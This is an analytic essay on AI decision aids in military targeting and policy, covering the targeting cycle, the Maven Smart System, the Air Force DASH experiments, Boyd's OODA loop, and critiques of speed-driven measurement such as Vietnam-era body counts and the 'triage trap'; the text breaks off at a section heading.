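# AI decision aids in war and policy: when faster and more numerous recommendations do not improve strategic outcomes

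## What military decision aids do and how they are measured

A military decision aid is software that turns data into information, options or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these aids to find targets, schedule aircraft, plan ammunition deliveries and compare courses of action, which are the alternative plans for a task that a staff offers its commander. Military writers call the newer kind AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS).

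*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Simple programs of this kind follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same answer. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Developers train newer systems on large amounts of data instead. The software learns patterns from the data and can then mark the tanks in a satellite image or draft a summary of the day's reports.

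Decision aids differ from autonomous weapons, which have received far more public attention. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision aid produces a list, a map or a plan, and a person decides what to do with it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, cover weapons but not decision aids. They think this gap is dangerous because the person who authorises a strike chooses among options that the software has already found, ranked and framed. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that calling the software "support" or an "aid" presupposes that it helps.

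What the software does all day is less dramatic than either debate suggests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list six functions that together define an AI-DSS:

- It ingests data of many kinds (sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply records, social media) into one knowledge base and keeps that base up to date.
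- It generates findings for a particular user. An artillery officer gets the likely threats, their priority and the units best able to fire on them; a supply planner gets the units most likely to run short.
- It enables users to build their own displays and workflows.
- It automates the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting an order and sending it to a gun battery.
- It shares the knowledge base with other authorised users, filtering out what they may not see.
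- It interfaces with existing systems, so that nobody has to retype data from one into another.

Only the second function produces recommendations in the ordinary sense. The others are clerical work: collecting, copying, formatting and passing on information. Doing all of this faster raises a staff's throughput, which is the number of recommendations, plans or targets that the staff and its tools produce in a given time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as their benchmark, where 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

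### One bridge through the targeting cycle

Targeting is the process of choosing what to act against, in what order and by what means. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the process into six phases that repeat throughout a campaign. Targeting for planned air strikes follows a 72-hour timetable, counted back from the day of the strike.

In a hypothetical case, an enemy army occupies a border province and gets most of its fuel and shells over one river bridge. The opposing government wants the enemy government to give up its claim to the province.

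The cycle begins when political leaders give strategic guidance, which the commander turns into objectives, priorities and limits. In this example, the aim is to starve the occupying force of supplies while sparing the civilians who live along the road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call understanding this guidance the most important activity in targeting because it guides every later step. The staff must also decide at this stage how it will recognise success. The air timetable allows twelve hours for objectives and guidance, and software does little of this work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for savings in each of the later planning steps but exclude this one because they consider it mainly strategic planning.

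Next, analysts study the enemy's supply network to identify the parts the enemy most needs. The bridge's importance depends on what crosses it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, states that no target matters merely because it exists. In its example, ground forces may want a bridge destroyed at a set time to trap the enemy, but if the enemy moves early and is about to attack across it, they may want it destroyed immediately. The analysts then nominate the bridge, and it competes with other nominations for a place on a priority list that routinely runs to hundreds of targets.

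This step takes about 24 hours, and staffs have done most of it in spreadsheets and slides. Copies become inconsistent, so one headquarters can move a target to the no-strike list while another still works from yesterday's version, and civilians may die as a result. A shared, current database removes much of the delay and some of the danger, so software greatly improves this step.

Planners then choose a weapon for the bridge based on the damage they want, such as closing it for a week or dropping it into the river. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can make this choice reliably. It still takes experienced people, though a decision aid can show them the available weapons, aircraft, crews and fuel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are much more hopeful about scheduling. Assigning aircraft, tankers and escorts to hundreds of targets resembles the routing problem that parcel companies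 solve by algorithm every day. Software could produce a first schedule in minutes, and the whole step, including human review and revision, might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

The commander has to approve the strike, and lawyers check it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. A decision aid can lay out the options with an estimate of the harm to civilians, but people still have to weigh one against the other. Once the commander has decided, software can write the detailed orders (call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling points) almost automatically, and aircraft then carry out the strike and destroy the bridge.

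The targeting cycle ends with assessment. Battle damage assessment covers whether the bridge span is down, whether trucks can still cross, and how much the supply network as a whole has lost. Decision aids already help with this, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to make it even faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place any further consequences outside the cycle's assessment phase. A separate, wider assessment, usually made later, covers whether the enemy's guns stop firing because they lack shells, or whether the enemy cabinet reconsiders its policy. A photograph can show a fallen span within hours, but a shortage at the front may take weeks to appear, and a change of policy may take months. This feedback delay, the time between an action and reliable knowledge of what it changed, tends to grow with each link in the chain of consequences. Faster planning does not shorten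 the part of the delay that depends on the enemy.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that a decision aid that does not yet exist could speed up steps that take 60 hours of the 72-hour timetable. These steps fall in the middle of the cycle, so the aid would leave the setting of aims at the start and the slow consequences at the end largely unchanged.

### From the bridge to the end state

Military writers sort these links by level of war. At the tactical level, units fight; for example, a few aircraft destroy a bridge. At the operational level, a commander arranges many such actions into a campaign, such as one to isolate the province. At the strategic level, a government decides what the war is for and how much to spend on it. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), the operational and strategic levels give tactical operations their context, without which they become "a series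 of disconnected and unfocused actions".

The scheme comes from the 1982 edition of the Army's main manual, which was meant to link tactical actions to military strategic objectives. Later writers extended it to national policy, and LeFever (2020) argues in *Levels of Failure* that it works badly there. The bridge example shows why that might be right. The collapse of a bridge reduces supplies through fairly simple mechanics, but whether the shortage changes policy depends on how a group of politicians reacts, which a staff can only estimate.

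The end state is at the top of the chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the military end state as "the set of required conditions that defines achievement of all military objectives" for an operation. More broadly, the end state also includes the political conditions a government wants. If the military end state is a province empty of enemy troops, the political conditions might be that the enemy government has dropped its claim to the province and will not send the troops back next year.

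Most confusion about decision aids comes from mixing up outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what an organisation does, such as striking targets or writing plans, and outcomes are the changes in the world that result. American doctrine makes roughly the same distinction between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness, which are currently defined in ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a handbook that the US armed services share. A measure of performance gauges how well a force carries out an action. A measure of effectiveness is "an indicator used to measure change in a current system state", which a staff obtains by comparing several observations over time. The handbook summarises the two as the questions "Are we doing things right?" and "Are we doing the right things?" respectively.

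American planners assess an operation link by link; the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the joint planning manual, names the links as task, effect, objective and military end state. For the bridge they might look like this:

| Link | In the bridge case | Kind of result | What a staff could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Aircraft attack the bridge | Output | Sorties flown, bombs on target (measures of performance) |
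| Effect | Fewer supplies reach the province | Outcome | Trucks arriving per day, compared with the weeks before the strike (measure of effectiveness) |
| Objective | The occupying force can no longer hold its positions | Outcome | Rate of enemy shelling, positions given up (measures of effectiveness) |
| End state | The enemy withdraws and its government drops its claim | Outcome | Troop movements, negotiations, public commitments |

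Success on the first row does not prove success on the second. ALSSA gives three reasons why a completed task may leave the situation unchanged. In the river example, the force may have performed the wrong task, because the supplies come by rail. It may have performed the right task poorly and left one lane open. Or the enemy may have countered it with a pontoon bridge two days later.

Measures further down the table are harder to choose, even on paper. ALSSA describes measures of performance as typically simple to choose and measures of effectiveness as typically challenging, and the handbook's worked example supports this. The objective is control of the air around a capital city, and the desired effect is an enemy air force reduced to below 30 percent. The measures of performance are straightforward counts of friendly sorties against enemy airfields and flights tracking enemy aircraft.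 The five measures of effectiveness include enemy patrols, contacts with enemy forces and "pessimistic signals" from one adversary to another, but none of the five directly measures the share of the enemy air force that survives.

A measure of effectiveness can show that something changed without showing why. Truck traffic might fall because of floods, or because the enemy had already planned a pause. ALSSA therefore tells staffs to record a baseline before the operation starts, test several explanations, and look for evidence against the one they prefer. This takes time and people, and a staff that doubles its output of targets also doubles the number of effects it would need to trace.

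The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve its objective if planners have not clearly tied the effect they want to that objective. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting that is disconnected from its objectives "target servicing", in which planners match whatever resources are available to whatever targets are on the list.

### The Maven Smart System and what its numbers count

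The best-known American decision aid is the Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for identifying objects in drone video. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, without much success, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. Other armed forces have their own aids, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta.

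Maven collects separate data streams and intelligence reports in one place. Users arrange the information on displays that suit their jobs, and several senior headquarters now brief their generals straight from the system instead of from slides. When a person approves an artillery strike, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire to the guns. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how an analyst would use a system of this general type. The screen would show a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. If the target is about to move, the analyst can ask for a new option that uses only the aircraft already overhead. The commander and the legal adviser then weigh that option and its new damage estimate.

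The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the head of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, who gave a figure of 20,000 active users in 2025, and report that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that in September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. The two officials may have counted users differently, but use has clearly grown.

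User counts are still output measures. They show how many people have adopted a tool, and demand from busy staffs is some evidence that it is useful, but they do not show whether anyone made better decisions with it. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of war with Iran, which is also an output measure and does not show whether decisions improved. Both numbers belong in the first row of the bridge table.

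People disagree about whether higher throughput helps achieve the end state, makes no difference, or gets in the way. Advocates of speed hold that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts (the OODA loop) faster than its opponent will win, so quicker and more numerous recommendations are themselves a strategic advantage. Critics of volume reply that a stream of targets and options takes up the time and attention commanders need to judge what the strikes are for. Others think both sides overstate the software's importance. They focus on policy and institutions, asking whether leaders have chosen an aim that force can achieve and whether anyone in the organisation has the standing to say that a campaign is not achieving it.

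## The case for faster decisions

The belief that the faster side wins comes largely from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and spent the rest of his life studying why people win and lose conflicts. He taught mainly from slides, and the 1987 version was published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). It describes fighting as a cycle that each side repeats: observe, orient, decide, act. Officers call this the OODA loop. To observe is to collect information, and to orient is to make sense of it using what one already knows and expects.

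### How a faster side spoils its opponent's picture

The idea began with fighter aircraft. In the Korean War, American F-86s did far better than the MiG-15s they fought. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of Boyd's lectures with commentary, Boyd credited good training, a cockpit with a clear view, and "fast transients", his term for quick changes from one manoeuvre to another. A MiG pilot who turned to follow an F-86 was responding to where it had been heading a moment earlier. If the F-86 then reversed its turn, the MiG pilot had to start again from a worse position.

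Boyd came to think that armies could do the same to each other. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), a slide guide from Slightly East of New, a website about his work, gives two of his other examples: the German armoured advance into France in 1940 and the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976. In each case, he thought, one side changed the situation faster than the other could take it in.

The hypothetical border province shows how this might work on land. Suppose the government's army needs one day to complete the loop and the occupying army needs three. On Monday the occupier's scouts see troops gathering in the north. Its staff spends Tuesday working out what this means, and its reserves reach the north on Thursday. By then the government's army has had three chances to do something else, and it has moved its main force south and destroyed the river bridge. The occupier's decision made sense given Monday's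 information, but by Thursday its reserves are in the wrong place and short of fuel.

If the faster side's loop takes *a* days and the slower side's takes *b*, the faster side has time to change the situation about *b*/*a* times before the slower side acts on what it saw. Here that is three times. The advantage grows if the surprise makes *b* longer. The occupier's commanders now have contradictory reports, so they ask for more scouting before they commit the reserves again, and their next loop takes four days. The government's army still needs one day, so the ratio rises from three to four even though that army has not become any faster. Boyd wanted a force to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time" at the same time.

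Boyd expected disrupted plans to damage trust as well. Officers who keep receiving orders that make no sense on arrival stop trusting headquarters, and headquarters stops trusting their reports. His slides list the results in order, from uncertainty and doubt through mistrust and confusion to fear, panic and chaos. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes this list as a spiral, a word Boyd did not use. By the end, the army still has most of its soldiers and weapons but can no longer act together. The theory appeals to strategists because it offers a way to win without destroying the enemy piece by piece.

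### What software adds

A modern headquarters receives far more information than its staff can read, so much of its decision loop consists of sorting, matching and passing things on, which software does quickly. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US military's National Defense University, argues that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks now move too fast for unaided people to follow. It argues that AI can combine the data and weigh the possible courses of action, and that as decision times shrink and machines do more of the orienting, the advantage passes to whoever can act coherently at the speed of a computer.

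This view is now American policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy's description of military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The strategy also calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables".

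That slogan conflates the speed of a commander's decisions in battle with the speed at which the department buys, approves and installs software. Most of the concrete measures concern the second. For example, a new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by law that slows the delivery of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* likewise quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth using the words "speed wins" about the office that is to bring in the new tools. The strategy assumes that fast adoption will lead to fast decisions and that fast decisions will lead to victory, but a force could well adopt AI quickly and decide faster without winning.

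On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI can now finish in seconds work that once took hours or even days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote his statement, in which he also promised that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

A defensive version of the argument is harder to dismiss. In Boyd's loop, a side benefits from acting faster than its opponent, not from speed alone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that China is experimenting with decision aids for tactical and strategic use. If both sides buy equally good software, neither gains on the other, but a side that refuses falls behind. A government can therefore doubt that speed wins wars and still have good reason to avoid being the slower side. However, any advantage it gains from being faster lasts only until the other side catches up.

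### Where the time savings are

Advocates often cite the XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people did the work of 2,000. The two staffs are hard to compare because the larger one was running the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and sensors, networks and ordinary office software improved over the next nineteen years. The ratio also depends a good deal on who counts as a member of the staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not describe a trial in which two teams worked through the same targets, one with the Maven Smart System and one without it.

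The gain is probably still large. If other changes since 2003 had already cut the staff needed from 2,000 to 200, the software would still have cut it another tenfold, to 20. But the figure measures labour, and does not show that the 20 people worked a hundred times faster or chose better targets.

Faster targeting also creates new bottlenecks, such as artillery running out of shells sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco devote one of their two case studies to this problem. To resupply artillery, a staff has to forecast what the guns will need, find out what they have left, order the difference and plan the deliveries. Units report their stocks on forms that are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, so planners fill the gaps by telephone, email and chat. Maven already holds the list of coming targets, so an extended version could continuously update a draft ammunition order and produce a delivery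 plan in minutes.

Their other case study is the 72-hour air tasking cycle, which dates from the Vietnam War. One of the two authors saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq. Franks would decide that a couple of dozen targets already on file had become urgent, then wait three or four days for aircraft to strike them. The target list locks 36 hours before flying starts. After that, each addition takes an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a new escort, tanker and time slot, and these changes force others throughout the plan. A few aircraft stand by for surprises, but far too few for dozens of late changes. Software could recalculate the schedule and show planners how each change would affect other missions.

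A decision aid could make the 72-hour cycle at most six times faster. Even if it cut the 60 hours of steps that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope to accelerate to nothing, the 12 hours for setting aims would remain. If it cut the 60 hours to 15, which would still leave people time to review the results, the cycle would take 27 hours and run a little under three times faster. Either would be a big improvement on practices that have hardly changed in half a century, but neither would come close to reducing days to seconds.

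The main obstacle to building such a tool is data. In one example, a target requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. But only the squadron's own files record whether those pilots are currently qualified to use that missile, so someone has to ask the squadron.

Speed matters most when information goes out of date within minutes. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence took to reach a cockpit over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 550 kilometres an hour covers more than 180 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it may have flown past a missile battery before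 the warning arrives. In three seconds it covers less than half a kilometre. Conley's figures are a commander's estimate, with no count of aircraft saved. The benefit is still easy to believe because the crew already knows how to respond to a warning.

Missile defence is the extreme case. A missile that flies one kilometre a second and appears on radar 60 kilometres away arrives in a minute, so the defending crew has less than a minute to decide whether to fire. In the 1980s the US military therefore gave its Patriot and Aegis air defence systems software that applied experts' rules. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, operators could switch these systems into a mode that engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. People still exercised judgment, but beforehand, when they wrote the rules and decided whether to switch the mode on.

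In both cases the enemy sets the deadline, nobody doubts the aim, and the result is visible almost at once. Few choices in a long campaign are like that. For example, whether and when to strike a bridge depends on what the government hopes the enemy cabinet will do, and a commander who takes another day to decide will not usually lose the war.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software against its own staff in three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers, most from private companies, built the tools in a couple of weeks, and military staff tried them on invented combat problems.

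The trade news site Breaking Defense covered all three. *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that in DASH-1, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario by conventional means and then a similar one with the AI tools. With the tools, they made decisions about seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machine's errors were on a par with human ones. The order of the two runs is a weakness, because the staff had already practised on a similar scenario by the time they used the tools. Having half of them start with the tools would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

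DASH-2 used a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per option (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He added that some of the software's options would not have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example: the software proposed infrared-guided weapons, which need a clear view of the target's heat, in cloudy weather.

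The Air Force's own account is more favorable. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as the human teams. Both accounts can be true, since people under pressure also produce bad plans. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

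Deciding takes longer than generating options. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of ten machine-made options, the checking takes 20 minutes, which is more than the human staff needed to write three of their own. The 400-fold figure therefore applies only to generating options. The gain for the whole decision depends on how many options somebody has to read and how hard the mistakes are to spot. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he favours narrow uses because experienced officers can then still sense what a sound answer should look like.

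In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British staff planned whole courses of action for problems that ranged from an air strike to protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

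Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under time pressure, which was also deliberate. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworded every passage so that its software could process them. The organisers also added the weather by hand because their simulation could not fully include it, and weather had caused at least one of the errors in DASH-2.

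The comparison is also statistically uneven, because the 97 percent is the result for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes the human planners in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Some of Ohlund's caveats, however, support using the tools. Real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, tired people and too much to read, and software that performs well in those conditions is worth having. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

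Here, "viable" means only that a force could carry out the option. The aircraft have the range, the tankers are in the right place, the weapon suits the target and the timings fit. In the river example, a viable plan is one that would bring down the bridge. Evaluators could give it full marks even if the enemy's supplies came by rail, or if losing the bridge made the enemy government less willing to negotiate. The DASH experiments measured how well people and machines prepare for the task, the first row of the earlier table, and were not designed to measure effects, objectives or the end state. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's own model, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for real planning staffs to use.

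### From the dogfight to strategy

Boyd puts orientation, rather than speed, at the centre of his theory. He calls it the most important part of the loop, and its *Schwerpunkt* (the German military word for the point of main effort), because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation depends on their culture, past experience and recent events. If a staff wrongly believes that a province relies on one bridge, a faster loop will lead it to destroy the bridge sooner and move on to the next target.

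He was also sceptical of the remedy the Pentagon now favours. After failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, he complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, more communications and better computers. He wanted commanders and subordinates to train together until they understood each other with few words. He warned that quick and varied action without that shared understanding leads to "confusion, disorder, and ultimately to chaos" on one's own side.

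Boyd's views on measurement also count against judging decision aids by throughput. He lists "body count" and targets destroyed as the measures of attrition warfare, the style of fighting he most wanted to replace. In manoeuvre warfare, he looked for mostly qualitative signs of success, such as spreading confusion or large numbers of prisoners. Under his scheme, the 13,000 targets struck in Iran are a measure of attrition.

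Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* distinguishes raw speed from what Boyd valued, which was quickness relative to a particular opponent. In its example, one side uses its understanding of how the other thinks to set up a deception, which does not require it to be fast in any absolute sense. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, similarly counts knowing when to slow down as part of "rapidity".

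People were reducing Boyd's theory to speed long before today's AI. Brown and Osinga recount that this popular reading had entered long-term US defence policy by 1996, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance" in *Joint Vision 2010*. Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote a doctoral thesis on Boyd, regards "rapid OODA looping" as a misreading. He thinks the theory is really about adaptability, meaning how well an organisation keeps correcting its picture of the world as the world changes.

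Scholars disagree about whether the OODA loop applies to strategy. Osinga sets out the objections, though he rejects several of them. Critics accept that a quicker loop helps in a dogfight, but say that speed matters relatively little at the strategic level or in a long civil war. James Hasik calls the step from dogfights to strategy an argument by analogy. J. P. Storr, a British officer, denies that armies have OODA loops. Unlike a single pilot, an army makes many decisions at once at different levels, and these overlap and interfere with each other. Others object that Boyd collected historical cases that suited him and never tested the idea against cases that might refute it. I think this last objection is the hardest to answer.

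The theory that the side with the faster decision loop wins cannot be proved wrong if historians judge which loop was faster only after they know who won. A proper test would have to time both sides' decisions before anyone knew the result.

The idea also has serious defenders. The strategist Colin Gray ranked Boyd among the outstanding general theorists of strategy and held that the loop applies at the operational, strategic and political levels of war. Brown and Osinga argue that Boyd looked well beyond tempo and studied how each style of war provokes a counter-style, which is a strategic question. These defenses make the theory more plausible but less useful to advocates of speed. A government that adapts better than its enemy may well win, but it adapts by noticing that its policy is failing, and faster target lists do little to help it notice.

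The 2003 invasion of Iraq offers evidence both for and against the value of faster decisions. Franks credited the quick victory over the Iraqi army partly to getting inside its decision cycle. The 72-hour air tasking cycle that frustrated him was evidently fast enough against a slower opponent. But the insurgency that followed lasted for years. Boyd's mechanism is much weaker against an opponent who doesn't have to react, and insurgents can often hide instead of responding to an army's moves and wait for its government to tire of the war.

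Proponents reply that speed and judgment do not conflict, because a staff can spend the time it saves on thinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this case for both of their examples. A planner who gets a delivery plan in minutes can respond sooner, or can use the spare hours to review the plan and explore alternatives. Officers freed from spreadsheets could work on larger operational and strategic questions. This is the best answer to the critics, and the technology does not prevent staffs from using the time this way. A late change to the air plan, for instance, may be valuable because the commander has reconsidered.

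Whether it happens depends on how commanders use the hours they save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how much time and how many people difficult judgments still require, and cut both. The published DASH results include speeds, quantities and validity rates, but not how the staff used the minutes they saved. If the enemy is also speeding up, there is more pressure to use that time on the next target.

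Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the US military to adopt these tools widely, but they write that acceleration "rarely yields significant operational improvement" unless a force also changes who decides, who checks the results and how people oversee the system.

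## The case that volume crowds out strategic judgment

Most critics of volume accept that AI makes staffs faster, but they argue that a force that prizes speed and volume can end up further from its political aims than a slower force would. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). He thinks armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks too few leaders ask whether they do.

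Critics have described several ways a surplus of good targets might do harm, even though a commander who receives 500 recommendations and needs 50 can ignore the rest. The evidence for these effects is very uneven.

### When the count becomes the goal

The oldest explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, gives the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of bridges destroyed may be a fair guide to an enemy's supply problems as long as planners choose bridges for their importance. Once superiors judge planners by that number, the planners have a reason to pick undefended bridges on empty roads, which raises the count without stopping the enemy's supplies.

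In 1964, during the Vietnam War, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, the patrols moved from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly. This could happen even if the patrols reported their monthly counts accurately.

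The body count, the tally of enemy dead, did far more harm. The United States never allowed its army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam, so American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which communist troops in the South were being killed faster than the other side could replace them. In a war without stable front lines, the body count seemed to show how close they were to that point.

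The US command in Saigon pressed its officers for high body counts, and those who reported low ones could be denied promotion. Some officers counted civilians caught in the crossfire, and others made numbers up. Moïse quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam. When Schwarzkopf told callers that he did not know the body count, they told him to invent one, so he would say 250. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, treats the episode as a warning to officers who now want AI to draft their plans.

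Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, shows the harm the incentive could do. One American division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies, which suggests many of the dead were unarmed. Askonas writes that officials trying to win over the rural population were furious because the operation undid years of their work, but the Army promoted the division's commander, Julian Ewell.

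Historians disagree about how much the body count explains. Askonas rejects the familiar version, given by the magazine Guernica, in which everything depended on this one statistic. The Saigon headquarters collected more than 180 measures, its commander, William Westmoreland, knew the weaknesses of the body count, and the overall total was probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Moïse also thinks the total may have been about right, because Americans missed many real deaths. Most of the communist soldiers who died were killed by bombing or disease where no American could count them, and these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones.

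On this account, the American command had a passable estimate of enemy deaths but still misjudged the war, badly underestimating both how many deaths North Vietnam would accept and how far communist units could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. The winning side also focused on casualty numbers. Communist Party leader Le Duan set absurdly high casualty goals for each campaign, according to DocsTeach, an educational site for archival documents. So an obsession with counting the dead cannot by itself explain why the United States lost.

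Most of this revision is consistent with Goodhart's law. Askonas argues that the damage occurred in the field, where officers held a command for six or twelve months. That was too little time to win support for a government, and the body count was the only number an officer could reliably raise. The pressure to show progress also distorted intelligence, because American commanders wanted a low figure for enemy strength. At the end of January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, the official estimate of North Vietnamese regular troops in the South was 55,744. By July, analysts had quietly raised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse suggests that commanders might have taken warnings of the offensive more seriously if the estimates had been honest.

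A count of targets struck is harder to fake than a body count because a camera records the crater. The coastal patrols are therefore a closer precedent for AI targeting than body counts are. Software that finds targets with little effort makes it easy to report an accurate and rising number of strikes, even as the strikes matter less and less.

### Options that never reach the commander

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes a different problem, which he calls the triage trap. He explains in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that the software filters the options before the commander starts to weigh them, so the commander ends up choosing the option it ranks first and never considers the ones it leaves out.

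Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should cast doubt on it, differs from the triage trap. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, while a commander in the triage trap sees one target and can only approve or refuse it. Talbert illustrates the difference with the US Patriot missile crews of 2003, who trusted the system's automatic classifications over what people had observed. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft, but he does not count it as a triage trap because the contrary evidence was available to the crews. Training in scepticism might have helped them, but it does not help an officer who never sees the alternative. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that software show rival targets and the uncertainty of its recommendations.

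Suppose a decision aid ranks everything that carries supplies to the army occupying the border province, and the river bridge comes first. But the government wants that army to go home, and the bridge may be its best way out. Leaving the bridge standing and telling the enemy so is a serious option that no list of targets would include.

Human staffs also filter nominations, so no commander has ever read them all. A tired staff officer can drop a good idea as completely as an algorithm can. Talbert accepts that the problem is old and says that AI speeds up pressures that institutions create. Software can also lengthen the list of options, as it did in DASH-2, but the extra ones there did not reopen the question of whether to attack the target at all.

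The evidence for the triage trap is thin. Talbert took part in an exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit, head down and in a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera a low priority. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's gait. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof. Measuring how often real commanders fall into the trap would be difficult, because someone would have to reconstruct the options the commanders never saw.

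### More lawful targets, more strikes

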